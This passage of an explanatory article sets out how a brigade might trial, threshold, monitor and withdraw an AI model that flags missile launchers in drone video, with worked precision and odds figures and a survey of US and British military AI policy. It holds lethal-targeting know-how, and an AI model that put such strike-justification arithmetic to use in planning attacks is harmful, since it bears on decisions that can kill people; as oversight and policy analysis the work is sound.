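About three launchers therefore escaped both the people and the software. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if the same things, such as a good camouflage net, hide launchers from both.

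The model also flagged 72 vehicles that weren't launchers, so its precision was 48 out of 120, or 40%. That is above the 20% needed for a drone flight in the earlier example but below the 95% needed for a strike. The 12 launchers that only the model found are the main reason to use it.

Reviewing the model's output takes 20 hours at ten minutes per alert. The more serious drawback is that nobody acted on those 12 launchers for up to two weeks, and some may have fired. A commander under heavy attack could reasonably cut the trial to a few days and accept a rougher estimate.

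US Central Command did something similar in exercises before relying on Maven's image recognition in operations. Kreps writes that American and NATO forces now use exercises to try out such tools. In Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces used a program called ConductorOS to combine sensor data during live firing and amphibious operations. She warns that the results may overstate a tool's readiness if the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. The brigade's trial has the great advantage of using video of the actual enemy, but it doesn't show how analysts will treat the boxes once they can see them.

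### Set a threshold for each task

The staff next sorts the 120 alerts by confidence score. Of the 50 that scored above 80%, 36 (72%) were launchers, compared with 12 (17%) of the other 70. The commander allows flights to the high-scoring alerts, and to the rest only when a launcher could reach a barracks, because finding one then justifies more wasted flights.

A commander can require that only they or a named deputy lower the minimum score, and that whoever does so write down what has changed about the risk. A shortage of targets should not count as a reason. Israeli officers described lowering the minimum score for Lavender on days when they had too few targets. A written rule would be most useful on those days, even though officers would want it least then.

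This has few drawbacks apart from some confusion when the setting changes between shifts. An article in The Cove suggests a spoken routine for targeting teams. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising a strike. The article presents the routine as a draft for units to try and reports no trial results.

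Saying a score aloud can also give false comfort. In the article's opening scenario, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software rates at 0.94. The officer doesn't know how often such scores have been right and has to ask by radio whether the allied or the Australian standard applies, and saying the score aloud would not help with either.

### Require an independent source before a strike

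Suppose the commander wants to use a high-scoring alert to help justify a strike. Such an alert has a 72% chance of being right, or odds of 36 to 14. A radar on another aircraft confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the chance to about 98%, which is enough for the strike.

If a third of the model's false alarms are metal decoys that also fool the radar, the radar confirms about 37% of the false alarms, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by only 2.5. The chance that the detection is correct is then 86%, and the strike fails the test. The staff needs a source that doesn't make the same mistakes, perhaps an intercepted radio message or a patrol that has seen the vehicle move.

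The Cove article recommends a second officer's approval when expected civilian harm passes a set level or an ally supplied the recommendation. A second officer's approval is easier to get than a second source, but it protects against different mistakes. Another officer reading the same file may spot bad reasoning or a missed restriction, but will probably also believe a false record like the one reported at Minab. A better question for such cases, from the article's draft script for legal officers, is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI".

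### Plant some known errors

Once analysts can see the model's labels, the brigade needs to know whether they still notice the wrong ones. Each month the staff slips 40 old clips with wrong labels into the queue. In one month, the analysts catch 30 of these, or 75%, and reject 60 labels on real video as wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the model made about 80 errors on the real video and the analysts missed about 20.

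The staff also adds clips where the model missed a launcher. If analysts find these launchers less often than they did in October, they have probably started looking only inside the model's boxes.

Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. For a military unit, the extra minutes of viewing matter less than the risk that a report of a planted launcher reaches an artillery crew. Each planted clip therefore needs an electronic tag that makes the system remove it as soon as the analyst answers. The 75% may also be misleading, because staff will tend to plant errors they already know about, and the model's newest errors may be harder to see.

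Analysts who know about the clips may look more carefully. That makes the measurement less representative of their normal work, but few commanders would object to the extra care. Knowing about the clips may also counteract the boredom of checking a tool that is nearly always right.

### Record the results and repeat the trial after updates

The brigade logs every flight to an alert, with the software version, weather, confidence score and what the drone found. The log has to include successes, because 15 failures could come from 20 flights or from 2,000. CSET recommends recording users' mistakes as well as the software's, in a system modeled on the services' existing ones for reporting accidents. Each entry takes only a minute or two, but getting people to be honest may be harder, especially if their superiors have praised the tool, as the US Army found with its Shadow drones.

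In mid-November the supplier sends a new version of the model. The staff tests it on 200 clips from October that the supplier has never seen, then runs it alongside the analysts for three days. A trial this short would reveal a severe drop in performance but probably not a small one. The new version does slightly better than the old one, and the commander signs a new page.

Not every unit will have time for a trial before it has to use the new version. The Cove suggests flagging recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag doesn't stop a strike, but it changes the paperwork and can trigger a review afterwards. That helps the unit learn but doesn't protect the people in the first wrongly labelled vehicle. When a tool contributes to strikes, a flag is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

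### The weather changes

In late November a heavy frost turns the fields white, a condition nobody had put on the list. But under the rules on the page, the staff must still count the results of each block of 20 flights to high-scoring alerts, and stop if nine or fewer find a launcher. At October's rate of 72%, bad luck alone would trigger this rule in about 1% of blocks. If the rate fell to 35%, the rule would be triggered in 88% of blocks, but if it fell only to 60%, in just 13%.

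This time eight of the 20 flights find a launcher. The commander suspends the permission, and the model goes back to the separate screen. Then it snows, and over the next ten days the model produces 40 high-scoring alerts, of which two are correct. Even allowing for luck, its precision is very probably below 17%, too low to justify a drone flight. The commander withdraws the model and sends the 38 false alarms to the supplier, who can use them for retraining. The model may return after the thaw, or sooner if a retrained version passes a new trial in the snow.

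Probasco and colleagues note that operators can only sometimes see a tool's performance getting worse. The analysts in this case might have noticed within a week that the boxes were mostly wrong. They would have been much slower to notice if the model had stopped marking launchers, because a missed launcher produces no alert for anyone to fly to and check. The planted clips don't help detect these misses unless some of them show frost. Only people who still search the video themselves are likely to notice the missed launchers.

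### Keep the old method in practice

The brigade now depends on its analysts to find launchers unaided. In October they found about 75%. If they have worked with the boxes on every shift since then, they may find fewer now.

CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) is a notice of Emelia Probasco's August 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. It describes the essay as being about how growing AI use affects military decision-making and human judgement, as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into both operations and training. Training matters because an officer who has never done a task by hand has no old skill to fall back on.

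Most research on lost skills comes from civilian work. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a study which found that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera. The article calls the study niche, but endoscopists search moving pictures for small abnormalities, so their task is closer to a drone analyst's than those in most research on AI and thinking. It is still very different from work in a wartime headquarters. The article itself focuses on critical thinking and research, which it says national security staff now often do with generative AI.

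Another article in The Cove warns that officers who let AI frame problems and generate options will drift "from thinking to supervising outputs". This is plausible, though the article argues it mostly from general principles. The Patriot crews did get worse at tracking aircraft, which is evidence that military skills can fade, but this was because of what they practised, and automation was at most part of the cause.

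The brigade could turn off the boxes for one shift in five. If analysts and model together find 95% of the launchers and analysts alone find 75%, the average falls to 91%. Analysts could instead practise on recorded video during quiet hours, which would avoid that loss but cut into their rest. Either way, the results show whether the analysts are still as good as they were in October, which a commander would want to know before the model fails.

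### Who would do this work?

A brigade staff in combat may have nobody free to plant clips and count flights. CSET therefore recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer, similar to the officers who run safety programmes, to teach colleagues about the tools, pass on new information, document failures and report them to a higher authority. CSET also recommends that operators qualify and recertify, and that people involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. The brigade could use its planted clips for the examination, and an analyst who qualified in October would have to qualify again on video of snow.

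Britain has created posts that partly resemble this. Each major organisation in its Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The idea predates CSET's 2025 report, since the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) already mention senior officers accountable for AI ethics.

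An officer at that level may oversee AI for tens of thousands of people and is unlikely to read one brigade's log of drone flights. CSET's proposal would put somebody in the unit, where the failures happen, but it would cost far more. According to the minutes, responsible AI "is not free", and training, skills and technical assurance are among the things to budget for. In the United States, even the Pentagon's central office for responsible AI was badly short of staff in early 2026.

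### What the rules leave to the commander

The main U.S. rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive also requires commanders and operators to take appropriate care and to have adequate training and doctrine. It sets no minimum accuracy and no minimum time for a check. The directive doesn't cover decision support systems such as the brigade's detector.

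As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update due on 3 September 2026, though it may have approved one without releasing it. President Trump's June memorandum also requires an annual review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, because lethal decisions are increasingly made there. However, its proposed definition still covers only systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it could exclude software that nominates a target and waits for an officer's approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

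Congress may regulate decision support systems first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would cover more than weapons, because it would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement. But the draft does not define this judgement, so an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could claim to have exercised it.

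Britain's policy, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is broader. It applies to the ministry's development and use of AI in general, so it should include a detector that only advises. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists the policy's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*). JSP 936 also requires people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, according to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice*, which is close to CSET's recommendation on training. But a British brigade can't use a principle of reliability to decide whether 40% precision is enough to justify a drone flight.

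In both countries, the commander still has to choose the minimum score and the second source, and decide when to withdraw the tool. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. A commander who has to answer for these choices has good reason to write them down.

### Do the checks cost too much speed?

Admiral Cooper has said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. Every check uses up some of the time saved, and the enemy may not check anything. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. The same article says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so Russia's lead may be smaller than this suggests.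 The warning is still fair, because an army that spends a year on trials can lose to one that starts using an adequate tool at once.

Most of the brigade's measures do not slow an engagement, however. By the time a truck appears on the screen, the commander has already written the permission and set the minimum score, and the planted clips and practice shifts happen at other times. Some also help an army learn faster, since it learns little from an engagement if nobody records the result. CSIS itself calls for systematic analysis after missions so that forces know where their autonomous systems fail.

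The objection is much stronger against the parallel trial, which delays use of the tool, and the second source, which delays the strike. The Cove suggests that units set in advance the longest delay a second officer may cause. They should also decide what happens when that time runs out. The default should be to hold fire, but if a launcher is about to attack a barracks, the commander may have to accept one very good source. There may be no time for a second officer or a second source when a missile is incoming.

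*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It makes a similar exception for time-critical defences and would let commanders waive the rule. A five-second delay would do little harm in most engagements and might stop an operator from approving everything by reflex, but it is too short for any check beyond a glance at the screen.
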